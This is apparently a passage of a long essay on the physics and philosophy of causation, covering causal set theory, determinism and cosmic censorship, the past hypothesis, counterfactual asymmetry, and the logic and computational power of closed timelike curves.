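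The theorem also requires more than two spacetime dimensions, as Parrikar and Surya (2011) note in *Causal Topology in Future and Past Distinguishing Spacetimes*. With one dimension of space, an event has two coordinates, u = ct − x and v = ct + x, and it can influence another event if both are larger at the other event. Stretching the u axis by any increasing function preserves this order, even if the function has kinks, so a map that preserves the order need not be smooth. In more dimensions, the light cones have too many directions to allow this. Parrikar and Surya also prove that the order determines the number of dimensions.

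### Order and counting

The order leaves out only the local scale, and counting events is one way to supply it. In 1987 Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed that spacetime consists only of separate elementary events and an order among them. They described it as a causal set, which is a partially ordered set with only finitely many elements between any two. The order determines the light cones, and the number of elements in a region determines its volume.

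Counting elements then gives durations. In flat four-dimensional spacetime, the region later than one event and earlier than another has volume (π/24) × T⁴, where T is the time a coasting clock records between them, in units where the speed of light is one. Physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become strong at the Planck scale. If there is one element per unit of volume at that scale, about 10¹⁷² elements lie between two clock ticks one second apart. Doubling the duration multiplies the number of elements by sixteen, but would multiply it by only eight in three-dimensional spacetime, so counting can also reveal the number of dimensions.

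Physicists compare a causal set with a smooth spacetime by scattering points through the spacetime at random and keeping only their causal order. The scatter must be random because a regular grid would pick out certain directions and speeds, which relativity forbids.

A causal set is an acyclic graph by definition, so it has the first of the four properties that make a universe causal. But Wüthrich and Huggett describe causal sets as less local than any relativistic spacetime. In an infinite flat spacetime, the events that a coasting clock could have left one unit of time ago form a surface that extends along the light cone without end. Each element therefore has infinitely many immediate predecessors, which are its parents if we read the links as arrows.

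The programme depends on a conjecture that one causal set cannot fit two spacetimes that differ on a large scale. Its founders called this the *Hauptvermutung* ("main conjecture"). Recent work has clarified the conjecture but not fully settled it. *On the Hauptvermutung of Causal Set Theory* (Müller 2025) proves a version for infinitely many points and refutes one for finitely many. Its simplest counterexample is a universe that is very thin in space and very long in time. A fixed number of random points in it will almost certainly form a single line, each earlier than the next. A universe twice as long but with the same total volume gives the same line, so the order of the points does not determine how long the universe lasts. Müller also found a finite version that holds if the points are evenly spread and spacetimes are compared by volume instead of duration.

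*Lorentzian Gromov-Hausdorff convergence and pre-compactness* (2025) proves that a sequence of causal sets can't converge to two different smooth spacetimes, provided that in both spacetimes one slice fixes the rest. Madsen (2026), in *On the Uniqueness of Embeddings of Causal Sets*, comes closest to what physicists want. He argues that if a finite causal set fits two spacetimes in order, volume and duration, the two spacetimes agree approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero as the points become denser. At high density, randomly scattered points almost surely give such a fit. Madsen's result is from June 2026, and *A Generating Polynomial for Convex Subsets of Posets* (2026) still listed the conjecture as open in October.

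Even a complete proof would leave harder problems. Almost all large causal sets have just three layers, so as universes they would last only three steps and would not resemble spacetime. The theory therefore needs a law that favours the rare sets that do. One candidate, by David Rideout and Sorkin, adds elements one at a time at random. But Anastopoulos points out that such rules do not produce Einstein's equations unless someone designs them to, and that nobody has shown how to recover a smooth four-dimensional spacetime from the discrete structure. Causal set theory so far gives a precise meaning to the idea that order is fundamental, but it has little evidence in its favour.

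### When one slice fixes the rest

Events can be computed one after another in a given order only if there is somewhere to start. In relativity the natural starting point is a Cauchy surface, a slice through spacetime that every possible path of a slower-than-light object crosses exactly once. A spacetime with such a slice is called globally hyperbolic.

Whether data on the slice fix everything else depends on the equations. *Determinism and General Relativity* (Smeenk and Wüthrich, 2020) contrasts relativity with Newton's physics, in which complete data on a slice guarantee nothing beyond it, because "space invaders", objects that come in from infinity in a finite time, could always arrive. For waves that obey a speed limit, a short argument shows that the data suffice. Suppose that two solutions agree on the slice. If the wave equation is linear, their difference is also a solution, and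 it has zero energy on the slice. Since energy can't enter faster than light, the difference still has zero energy at every later point whose whole past light cone passes through the slice, so the two solutions agree there too.

General relativity allows spacetimes for which this fails. *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* (Van de Moortel, 2025) describes the best-known example, Roy Kerr's standard solution for a rotating black hole. Deep inside the black hole is a boundary called a Cauchy horizon. Data on a slice outside determine everything up to the horizon, but the equations allow spacetime to continue smoothly beyond it in more than one way, and the data do not determine which. The present state of the universe would therefore not determine the future of an astronaut who crossed the horizon.

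Roger Penrose conjectured that this happens only in idealised solutions. Someone approaching the horizon would receive light from the whole future of the outside universe in a finite time. The light would become so compressed and energetic that any small disturbance should turn the horizon into a singularity at which spacetime ends. Strong cosmic censorship is the conjecture that, for all but exceptional starting conditions, spacetime cannot be continued past what the slice determines. Van de Moortel notes that whether this is true depends on how smooth a continuation must be to count as a solution.

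Sources disagree about whether determinism survives if spacetime does end at a singularity. *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship* (2021) treats the unknown fate of someone who falls into one as flagrant indeterminism, even though the spacetime may be globally hyperbolic. Van de Moortel reports the more common view that determinism survives, since no later state is left to predict.

Smeenk and Wüthrich consider three grounds for assuming global hyperbolicity, without choosing among them. Physicists could require it because physics hardly makes sense without it, try to derive it from weaker assumptions, or hope that a theory beyond general relativity will rule out spacetimes that lack it. General relativity permits a well-behaved causal order but doesn't require one, so physicists usually add it as an assumption.

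### An orderly beginning

Data on a Cauchy surface fix the past as well as the future, which brings back Russell's difficulty. Reversing every relation in a causal order gives another causal order with the same geometry. The laws of physics hardly help to choose between the two, because they are nearly the same in both directions of time. A few particle decays differ, but much too slightly to explain why people can cook eggs but cannot uncook them.

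Most attempts to find the missing direction begin with entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. A gas spread through a box has far more arrangements than a gas squeezed into one half. If a hundred molecules are placed at random, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is less than one in 10³⁰. This explains why gases spread, but the same argument applies equally well backwards in time. Given only a half-melted ice cube, the laws make it overwhelmingly likely that the cube was more melted an hour ago, and that any photograph showing it larger formed by chance and doesn't record the past. To block this conclusion, the philosopher David Albert adds the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

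A simple reversible world shows how an orderly start can supply a direction that the rule lacks. The world is an endless line of cells, each alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next tick if an odd number of these three are alive: its left neighbour now, its right neighbour now, and the cell itself one tick ago. The same rule recovers the past from the future, so it has no preferred direction. If the line is empty at ticks 0 and 1, it stays empty for ever. We can change this history by bringing one cell to life at tick 100, leaving tick 99 empty, and applying the rule both ways from those two ticks.

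| Tick | Living cells in the altered history |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 50 | 49 |
| 98 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 |
| 150 | 51 |

After tick 100, the living cells form a widening triangle in which every second cell is alive. Someone who arrives at tick 150 can trace the triangle's edges back to where they meet and work out where and when the change happened. The triangle is a record of the change only for someone who assumes that the line was empty beforehand. Applied backward, the rule implies a past in which 99 evenly spaced living cells close in on a single spot. The rule allows this past, which conflicts only with the empty start. Anyone who knows that the line began empty will therefore treat the new cell as an intervention, which means keeping the old past, counting the cell as an exception to the rule, and calculating only the future.

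Real decisions are presumably not exceptions to the laws. Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer can do without exceptions because the past hypothesis describes the start only in outline, and an immense number of exact starting states fit the description. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, describes Loewer's analysis of "what if" statements as built on Albert's work. In outline, the chance that B would follow if someone decided on D at noon is

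P(B | D, the large-scale state of the world at noon, the past hypothesis)

with probabilities that the laws and a uniform spread over the possible starting states provide. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to a president who might have pressed a button. Most histories in which he presses it have a visibly different future, but their past looks much the same. The reason is that the world at noon is full of records, such as photographs, fossils and memories, and given an orderly start these nearly fix the large-scale past. No similar records fix the future.

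The account therefore explains why people hold the past fixed when they deliberate, which Russell's equations left unexplained. But if the laws are deterministic, a different decision at noon requires a slightly different state at every earlier moment, back to the beginning. The differences are microscopic and nobody could use them, so the account rules out only usable control over the past, not all dependence of the past on present decisions. It also assumes the low-entropy start without explaining it.

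### Lewis's small miracles

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis tried to derive the direction of causation without mentioning entropy. On his account, a statement such as "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" is true if there is a war in the possible worlds most like the actual one in which he presses it. Similarity depends first on avoiding large violations of the actual laws, then on matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and only after that on avoiding small violations.

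None of these rules includes a direction of time. Lewis thought the direction would come from the facts. A world can match ours exactly until just before the button is pressed and then diverge through one small miracle, perhaps a few extra nerve impulses in Nixon's brain. Making it match ours again afterwards would take a large miracle, because pressing the button leaves fingerprints, sound waves, light and memories, and every one of these traces would have to disappear.

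The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) that this is wrong about many ordinary events. Suppose that someone cracks an egg into a hot pan at eight o'clock and that it has cooked by five past. If the motion of every molecule were reversed at five past eight, the egg would uncook and jump back into its shell, but only because those motions fit together exactly. If the motions were also changed slightly, the egg would instead sit in the pan and slowly cool. In the ordinary direction of time, that altered history is one in which a cold cooked egg that nobody ever cracked warms up by itself until five past eight. With one small miracle at that point, the world then matches ours forever.

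By Lewis's rules this world should be about as similar to ours as the one he wanted, so his analysis gives no reason to say that the past would have been the same. His mistake was to think that the traces of an event are hard to produce without the event. Elga's thesis, *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and Conscious Experience* (2001), states the general lesson that processes that increase entropy are extremely sensitive to small changes in their final state. The line of cells has the same symmetry, since one exception at tick 100 can join an empty past to a triangle in the future, or a triangle in the past to an empty future. The second history looks absurd only to someone who already assumes an orderly beginning, so Lewis's account seems to need the past hypothesis.

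### A start that shares nothing with the law

Dominik Janzing, Rafael Chaves and Bernhard Schölkopf describe the special character of the start differently in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015). Their measure is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a complete description of something. Write K(s) for this length when s is the initial state, and K(s | D) for the length when the program can consult the law D for free. The principle is that the initial state and the law share no information, so that knowing the law doesn't shorten the description of the state:

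K(s | D) = K(s)

(This and the following steps hold up to a small constant.) Let the law be reversible and let D(s) be the final state. Anyone with the law and the final state can recover the initial state, so K(s | D) can be no larger than K(D(s)). Together with the principle, this gives

K(s) ≤ K(D(s))

The shortest description of the state therefore never gets shorter, which is a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If this description gets longer, the final state does share information with the law, because "run this law from that simple start" is then a shorter description of the final state than any that leaves out the law.

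Separate changeability, applied to an input and a mechanism, can also indicate which of two variables is the cause. The probabilities alone often leave this question open. Suppose that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and that y = x². The values of y are then concentrated near zero, with density 1/(2√y). If y were the cause, the rule would be x = √y, whose slope is also 1/(2√y). The density of the cause would match the slope of the rule exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. If x is the cause, no coincidence is needed, because its even distribution is unrelated to the rule y = x².

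Nobody can compute K in general, so researchers must use a cruder measure. The principle also assumes a direction, because it requires the first state, but not the last, to be independent of the law. It does not imply that the universe began in a simple state. A thoroughly random first state could also be independent of the law, and it would leave little room for disorder to grow. The principle is perhaps best seen as a supplement to the past hypothesis, because it adds that the simple first state was not arranged to suit the law.

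### The standpoint of an agent

In *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* (1994), Price explains the direction of causation by arguing that the asymmetry of dependence comes from the perspective of agents who deliberate. An ideal process of deliberation has an order even when viewed all at once: information comes in, the agent weighs the options, and an action follows. Agents take as fixed what they can know about before choosing, and they treat the rest as open. Agents elsewhere in the universe might be oriented the opposite way in time, and they would label causes and effects the other way round.

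Price accepts that people can't change yesterday's weather by looking at it differently. His view does not make the direction of causation a matter of choice, because human beings have no control over their orientation in time. Given that orientation, he says, it is objectively true that they can't affect their past. In his view, these limits are so familiar that people mistake them for a feature of the world itself.

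This answers the charge that the direction is arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why attempts to control the past fail. East is to the right of someone facing north and to their left once they turn round, but turning round doesn't change which places they can walk to. If the direction of causation were only a matter of perspective in this way, it shouldn't affect what agents can bring about either. In fact it makes an enormous difference, which is the same for everyone anyone has met. An agent with the opposite perspective in time, in this part of the universe, would need memories of what we call the future, and there are no records from which it could form them.

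Price's later work with the physicist Ken Wharton helps fill this gap. In *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023) and *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024), they observe that experimenters control the initial conditions of their experiments but not the final ones, and suggest that this asymmetry comes from the universe's low-entropy start (the past hypothesis). They think agency plausibly depends on it too. They use this idea in arguments about quantum theory, but the idea doesn't depend on those arguments. On this version, people describe the world in terms of causes with a direction because of their standpoint as agents, and every agent nearby shares that standpoint because of the low-entropy start.

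In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), the physicist Carlo Rovelli explains the physical part of causation's direction by dissipation. When a meteorite makes a crater on the Moon or a step leaves a footprint, something arrives with more energy than its target and loses part of it there as heat. This dissipation gives the process its direction in time. Rovelli accepts the view that a cause is something one could intervene on, and says that dissipation determines which correlations people read as causal. In his view, fundamental mechanics has no causation because it has no dissipation.

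Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a causal agent as a physical system, a machine that uses a supply of low-entropy energy to stay away from equilibrium. It has sensors, actuators (parts that act on the surroundings), a memory of what both have done, and a learning system that searches these records for patterns. They claim that causal relations are relations between the sensor and actuator records inside the machine. Agents with different histories have different memories, and in this sense causation is relative to a perspective. But every such machine runs on the same kind of energy supply and produces waste heat, so the asymmetry between cause and effect has a physical basis that the agent does not choose.

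This makes Price's agents less mysterious, but it may locate too much of causation inside the agent. If causal relations hold only between an agent's records, it is hard to explain why an actuator that works for one agent also works for the next, or what made craters before there were any agents, though Rovelli's account can readily explain the craters.

In *How do we Observe Relational Observables?* (2024), Adlam objects to the usual thermodynamic account, in which people's control over the future is an illusion that arises because they remember the past but not the future. Adlam finds it oddly one-sided to treat awareness as real and agency as an illusion, since the two occur together in experience and perhaps can't be separated. The objection counts against anyone who concludes from the past hypothesis that control is unreal. It is less of a problem for those who think memory and control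 are both real and both depend on the same orderly beginning.

If that is right, causation could have an order but no direction in some places. In a region that had reached equilibrium long ago, light cones would still determine which events could influence which. But no process there would leave lasting traces, and no machine of Milburn and Shrapnel's kind could run, so nothing would distinguish cause from effect.

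## What would a universe with time loops be like?

In a universe with a time loop, some event is among its own causes. The smallest example needs only one bit, which is either 0 or 1. A machine reads the bit at nine o'clock, applies a fixed function f to it and sends the result back to eight o'clock, where it becomes the bit that the machine will read at nine. The bit b must therefore satisfy

b = f(b)

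If f copies its input, b = 0 and b = 1 both satisfy the equation, so two histories are consistent. If f flips its input, no history is consistent, because b would have to be both 0 and 1. If f is constant, exactly one history is consistent.

The flip is a small version of the grandfather paradox, in which a traveller kills an ancestor and so is never born to make the journey. The copy corresponds to a less dramatic puzzle, in which someone receives a mathematical proof from the future, writes it out and later sends it back. The proof then exists although nobody worked it out.

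The product formula for causal models also fails on a loop. Let i be the bit that arrives and o the bit that leaves, so that the formula reads P(i | o) × P(o | i). In an acyclic model, the products for all possible cases add up to 1. Yudkowsky remarks in *Causal Universes* that multiplying the two tables of a loop gives nonsense. For this one-bit loop, the products add up to 2 for the copy, 0 for the flip and 1 for the constant, which is the number of consistent histories in each case. In *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order*, Baumeler and Wolf (2015) call a world logically consistent if the total is 1 whatever the people in it choose to do.

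### A loop in the Game of Life

Yudkowsky adds a time loop to Conway's Game of Life, on a four-by-four grid that lasts three ticks. Every cell follows the usual rule, except that the cell in row 2, column 2 takes its state at tick 2 from its state at tick 3.

The cell's state at tick 3 depends in the ordinary way on how many of its neighbours are alive at tick 2. If two are alive, the cell keeps its state, so the loop is a copy. Any other number makes the cell alive or dead regardless of its earlier state, so the loop is a constant. Only a flip would rule out a consistent history, and no number of neighbours in Life both kills a living cell and revives a dead one. Every starting grid therefore has at least one consistent history.

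Some starting states have two consistent histories. Suppose the only living cells at tick 1 are the first three in row 2. In ordinary Life, this row becomes a column at tick 2 and a row again at tick 3. With the loop, the cells above and below the centre still come alive at tick 2, but the central cell has two living neighbours, so it copies its own future state. If it is alive, everything happens as in ordinary Life. If it is dead, the other two cells die of isolation and the grid is empty at tick 3, which is consistent with the central cell being dead.

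Every local rule in this world is deterministic, yet the state at the first tick doesn't determine the later ones. The rules don't assign probabilities to the two histories either, just as Newton's laws don't assign any to when the mass slides off Norton's dome. Nobody could explain why the central cell is dead by pointing to an earlier state that made it dead.

A program can't compute such a history tick by tick, since it needs tick 3 to work out tick 2. Yudkowsky's solution is to list all 2^48 candidate histories and discard those that break a rule. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would finish in a little over three days. A quicker method works here because only one bit travels back. The program runs each of the 65,536 starting grids forward twice, once for each possible value of that bit, and keeps a history if it sends back the value the program assumed. But every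 further bit sent back doubles the number of runs, and both methods would be infeasible for a loop that could carry a person.

Time travel that changes the past is much easier to simulate. Yudkowsky imagines a program that saves a copy of its simulated world every nanosecond. When someone travels from nine o'clock back to eight, the program loads the copy from eight, inserts the traveller and continues from there, discarding the old nine o'clock. Flipping the bit on each trip then causes no contradiction. The bit is 0 in the first version of eight o'clock, 1 in the second, 0 in the third, and so on for as long as the program runs. These versions have a clear causal order in the computer's own time, which Yudkowsky calls metatime.

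Relativity has no metatime, and each event happens once. Gavassino (2024), in *Life on a closed timelike curve*, points out that if a traveller returned to the starting point and found different facts there, that would be a different event. The path would wind upwards like a helix and never close. A true loop in general relativity must therefore be self-consistent.

### Loops in general relativity

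In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution of Einstein's equations with closed timelike curves through every point. The philosopher Alasdair Richmond describes it in *Inference* (2018). Gödel's universe is infinite, does not expand and contains a uniform fluid whose rotation balances gravity. It has no special axis, and every observer moving with the fluid seems to be at the centre of the rotation.

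The rotation tilts the light cones, and the tilt increases with distance from whichever observer one takes as the centre. Consider a circle of radius r around that observer, at a single value of Gödel's time coordinate. The metric gives its squared length as a positive number times

sinh²r − sinh⁴r

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which starts at zero and grows ever faster. For small circles the result is positive, as it is for a circle drawn on paper. Once sinh r exceeds 1, which happens at about 0.88 of the model's unit of length, it becomes negative. A negative squared length here marks a path that something slower than light could follow. Anyone who flew round a circle that large would always move forward locally and would return to the event they left.

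Traveling around a time loop in Gödel's universe would require about 71% of the speed of light, and even a rocket that turned matter completely into energy would need fuel heavier than itself. Our universe also differs from Gödel's, because its galaxies are moving apart and it doesn't appear to rotate. But Gödel showed that general relativity permits time loops, so whether time has a consistent order depends on how matter happens to be arranged.

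Gödel saw that a time traveller might meet a younger self and do something that the traveller remembers not happening. He answered in a draft that the contradiction presupposes a freedom to decide otherwise, which already conflicts with strict determinism in a world without loops. David Lewis, in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), gave the answer that most philosophers now start from. His traveller, Tim, goes back to 1920, buys a rifle and lies in wait the following year to kill his grandfather. Tim can do it, given his training, his weapon and a clear view, but he can't, given also that his grandfather lived for decades afterwards. Lewis saw no contradiction, because "can" means "is compatible with the relevant facts" and the two statements take different facts into account. In the same way, Lewis could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right kind of larynx, but he couldn't,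 because he had never learned it.

Tim will fail to kill his grandfather for some ordinary reason, such as a jammed rifle. This is consistent, but strangely, a thousand trained assassins who went back to kill their own young grandfathers would all fail too, through jammed rifles, slips and changes of heart. Causal models usually treat such accidents as independent of what people are trying to do. On a time loop, accidents and intentions would be correlated, even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause in the past.

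Physicists expected similar trouble with billiard balls. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues (2017) describe the standard case in *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice*. A wormhole is a tunnel between two distant places. If one of its mouths moves fast enough for a while, a clock there falls behind, and the tunnel comes to lead into the past. Someone throws a ball into it so that the ball should emerge earlier and knock its younger self off course. But there is a consistent solution, in which the older ball comes out at a slightly unexpected angle and gives the younger one a gentle knock, sending it into the wormhole along the path that leads to that angle. Physicists have found solutions for every starting condition they studied, even with friction and exploding bombs. Balls have more room for consistent solutions than bits do because a knock can have any strength between a full hit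 and a miss.

Time loops may be physically impossible. In 1992 Stephen Hawking proposed the chronology protection conjecture, that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from forming. The expected mechanism is that quantum fluctuations in empty space would circulate wherever a loop was about to form and build up enough energy to change the geometry of spacetime first. Gavassino notes that physicists have derived versions of it within string theory. The conjecture remains unproven because there is no accepted theory of quantum gravity.

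### Deutsch's rule

Probabilities allow a similar compromise for bits. If the loop flips the bit, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent. Let p be the chance that the bit is 1. The flip turns p into 1 − p, so the chance stays the same all the way round if p = 1/2.

In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch made this the rule for quantum systems. A density matrix is a table of numbers that gives the chances of every result of every measurement on a system. Let ρ be the density matrix of the system on the loop, let σ be that of a system that arrives from the ordinary past, and let U be the interaction between them. Deutsch requires that

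ρ = Tr[U (σ ⊗ ρ) U†]

The right-hand side describes combining the two systems, letting them interact and then ignoring the one that continues into the ordinary future. The remaining system's state must equal the state that came in. A solution always exists for systems with finitely many states. If we start with any ρ, apply the right-hand side repeatedly and average the first n results, one more application changes the average only by the difference between two states divided by n. This change shrinks to zero as n grows.

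The rule can have more than one solution. If the loop copies a bit, for example, every value of p satisfies it. *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach* (2026) adds that the rule applies to the quantum state and does not by itself pick out a path that takes an actual particle back to its starting point. Deutsch himself thinks the traveller arrives in a different world from the one they left. Richmond doubts whether such a traveller is still on a closed curve.

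A rival model uses postselection, which discards inconsistent histories and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *An equivalence between time-symmetry and cyclic causality in quantum theory* (2025) develops this model further. Suppose that the machine on the loop is meant to flip its bit but fails one time in a million. Under Deutsch's rule, it still fails only that rarely, and the bit is random. Under postselection, it certainly fails, because only histories with a failure are consistent. Lewis's Tim seems to live in a world that follows the postselection rule.

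### What a loop could compute

Finding a consistent history can require an enormous search. If the laws of physics guaranteed a consistent history, a computer with access to a time loop could use the result of that search. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved that, under Deutsch's rule, classical and quantum computers with loops can both solve every problem in PSPACE, a result summarised in *Whether a quantum computation employs nonlocal resources is operationally undecidable* (2025). PSPACE is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (a polynomial in the size of the problem), however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Most computer scientists believe that even quantum computers can't solve all such problems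 quickly without a loop, though nobody has proved it.

The proof has two halves. For the first, take a program that uses little memory but may run for an astronomical time before it answers yes or no. Let the loop carry a snapshot of the program's memory together with one extra answer bit. On each trip round the loop, the computer does very little:

- If the program in the snapshot has not finished, the computer advances it by one step and leaves the answer bit alone.
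- If the program has finished, the computer writes its verdict into the answer bit and resets the memory to the starting state.

Each trip around the loop changes the snapshot, so no single snapshot is consistent, but a probability distribution over snapshots can be. Suppose the program passes through memory states 1, 2 and 3 and then answers "yes". State 3 leads back to state 1 and sets the answer bit to "yes", whatever it contained before. Probability can therefore move from "no" to "yes" but never back, so a distribution that reproduces itself must put no probability on "no". The only such distribution gives each of the three states a probability of one third, always with the answer "yes". Anyone who reads the answer bit learns the program's answer at once, even if the program needs 2^100 steps.

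The second half shows that even a quantum computer with access to a loop can solve only problems in PSPACE. Deutsch's condition is linear in ρ, so it can be solved as a set of linear equations. There are exponentially many of them, but an ordinary computer, given enough time, can solve them in little memory by recalculating each number when needed instead of storing them all. This covers both quantum and classical loops, so a quantum computer would have no advantage over an ordinary one in a world with such loops.

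The first half needs extremely reliable hardware. If the program takes 10^15 steps and the answer bit flips by accident once in 10^12 steps, about a thousand accidents occur for each correction, and the distribution ends up evenly split between yes and no. Error correction could make accidents much rarer, but they have to be rarer the longer the computation is. The result also depends on Deutsch's rule, so someone who is convinced that no physical device could solve these problems might reject that rule and still accept loops.

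### Three laboratories

Tim fails because the facts limit what he can do. Baumeler and Wolf asked whether a world could have time loops without limiting what anyone can do. In their model, each laboratory receives one bit from outside, applies any operation to it, and sends one bit out. A fixed rule outside the laboratories determines which bits they receive based on the bits they send. The rule is acceptable only if a consistent history exists for every choice of operations.

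Neither one laboratory nor two can be on a real loop of this kind. If the bit a single laboratory received depended on the bit it sent, the rule would either copy or flip that bit. The laboratory could then flip its bit if the rule copies, or copy it if the rule flips, and no history would be consistent. If two laboratories each received a bit that depended on what the other sent, one could simply pass its bit on, which would put the other on a loop with itself. So at least one of the two must receive a constant bit, and an ordinary causal order with that laboratory first explains the results in both.

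With three laboratories, something new is possible. Laboratories A, B and C receive the bits a, b and c and send out x, y and z, and the rule outside is

a = (not y) and z

b = (not z) and x

c = (not x) and y

Each input is 1 only if one neighbour sends 1 and the other sends 0. For two choices of operations, the table lists each combination of inputs and the inputs the rule would then produce. A history is consistent only if the two sets of inputs match.

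| Inputs a, b, c | Result if all three copy | Result if A flips and the others copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | **0, 0, 0** | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | **0, 1, 0** |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Each column has exactly one match, in bold. When A changes from copying to flipping, B's input changes from 0 to 1, so A can send B a message. Since the rule treats the three alike, B can also send a message to C, and C can send one to A. No order of the three laboratories allows this, because whichever came first would have to receive a constant input.

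The rule avoids contradictions because each laboratory's output controls the direction of influence between the other two. If C sends 0, a is always 0 and b equals x, so A can influence B but not the reverse. If C sends 1, b is always 0 and influence can run only from B to A. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues, who credit the physicists Mateus Araújo and Adrien Feix with finding this rule, prove that a rule for three laboratories is acceptable exactly when it has this one-way property for every pair. They also prove that if every choice of operations has at least one consistent history, then every choice has exactly one. So a rule that excludes the grandfather paradox for all choices also excludes the ambiguity of the copying loop.

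Tobar and Costa (2020), in *Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice*, extend the condition to any number of laboratories. If one fixes the outputs of all but two laboratories, influence between those two may run in at most one direction. For three laboratories with single bits, there is only one process without a causal order, apart from relabelling. For four, they found many different ones.

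The rule for a, b and c loses information, whereas the fundamental laws seem to be reversible. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues show how to extend the rule to a reversible one. They add three bits e, f and g from the ordinary past and flip a if e is 1, b if f is 1 and c if g is 1. They also send copies of x, y and z to the ordinary future. Someone with the copies and the bits a, b and c can then calculate everything that went in. Tobar and Costa point out that colliding billiard balls can carry out any such reversible rule, so four wormholes and enough balls could in principle realise one of their four-laboratory processes.

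The laboratories keep their freedom because the rule outside them is of a rare kind. There are 8^8 ways, almost 17 million, to assign three input bits to every combination of three output bits. Baumeler and Wolf's count shows that only 744 of them are acceptable, and that 64 of those lack a causal order. No known argument shows that wormholes would produce one of the 64. Adlam stresses that the processes are possible in logic and that nobody knows whether the actual world allows them. Even so, they separate two parts of the claim that a universe is causal. Order fails, but anyone can still change one laboratory's operation and leave the outside rule and the other laboratories' operations as they were. (Physicists have a quantum version of this model, with further possibilities.)

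### Memory on a loop

Someone who travels round a closed timelike curve might not be able to remember the trip, even if the trip is logically consistent. Entropy depends only on a system's state, so a system that comes back to the same event in the same state must have its original entropy. Carlo Rovelli, in *Can we travel to the past?* (2019), infers that entropy can't rise all the way round such a curve. If it stays constant, every process is reversible and no memories form. Otherwise, it rises along one part of the loop and falls along another.

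Gavassino derives this behaviour from quantum mechanics for a sealed spaceship in a rotating universe like Gödel's. The ship circles the axis of symmetry, so for its passengers the passage of time is the same thing as a rotation. A full turn brings every quantum system back to its original state. If H is the operator for the ship's energy and T is the time that a clock on board measures for one circuit, then

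e^(−iHT/ħ) = 1

up to a constant that one can absorb into H. Each energy level of the ship must then be a whole multiple of 2πħ/T. For a loop that lasts a year, the spacing is about 10⁻²² electronvolts, far too small to notice, but it forces everything on board to repeat. An unstable particle that decays early in the trip comes together again from its fragments at the end. Ordinarily, the wait for such a coincidence would grow exponentially with the number of particles.

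Passengers' memories undergo the same reversal. If someone on board sees a coin land heads and remembers it, the rest of the loop returns both the coin and the person's brain to their states before the observation. Experienced time therefore runs from the event of lowest entropy to the event of highest entropy in both directions, rather than all the way round the loop, so the ship has two separate histories with the same beginning and end. Near the beginning, ordinary causal explanation fails. A book found there has no author, and a passenger's memories of earlier events are false, since nothing with lower entropy came before to produce them. Gavassino suggests that an old man on board who claimed to be a young passenger's future self would more likely be a chance arrangement of matter with false memories.

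In *Compactified Time and likely Entropy*, Nielsen and Ninomiya find instead that entropy stays constant if the whole world is closed in time. Rovelli's argument allows both results. Gavassino's proof assumes a fixed spacetime and a ship that stays sealed for the whole circuit, so it doesn't directly cover a traveller like Tim, who joins a loop from outside. It also doesn't cover the experimenters in the three laboratories, because they may erase information by dumping it off the loop. But if everything in a region went round together, nobody there could keep a record of a completed circuit.

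### Could only causal universes be real?

Yudkowsky's suggestion that only causal universes can be real comes from a thought experiment about his search. The grid is now large enough to contain people, and an immense computer lists every possible history and marks with a 1 those that obey the rules, time loops included. Some marked histories describe people who remember travelling in time. Yudkowsky asks whether their experiences were real, given that no event in their world was computed from earlier ones, and says that he doesn't know. But we seem to live in a causal world, out of all the worlds logic allows, and he takes this as a hint that the others may not be able to be real, or at least to contain conscious beings.

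His readers offered other explanations for the same fact. Intelligence is useful only where events are fairly predictable, so observers may evolve mostly in causal worlds even if all the others exist. Alternatively, worlds that are easy to compute may carry more weight than those that need an exponential search. Either would make it unsurprising that we find ourselves in a causal world, so the hint is weak.

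Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had confused causality with locality. In this reader's view, a time loop gives the moment of arrival a huge number of parents but leaves the graph acyclic. The loop in the small Game of Life supports this. The looped cell's state at tick 2 depends on how many neighbours are alive at that tick, which depends on the sixteen cells at tick 1. One can therefore remove the arrow from the future and give the cell sixteen parents in the past, plus a coin toss for cases where two histories fit. The new model is acyclic and allows the same histories.

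The two models still disagree about interventions. If someone outside the grid sets the cell to "alive" at tick 3, the model with the loop implies that the cell was already alive at tick 2, while the acyclic model implies no change at tick 2. So the reader is right that no record of undisturbed histories could prove that a loop exists, and Yudkowsky's claim that a world with a loop is different also holds, as long as it means that interventions would have different results.

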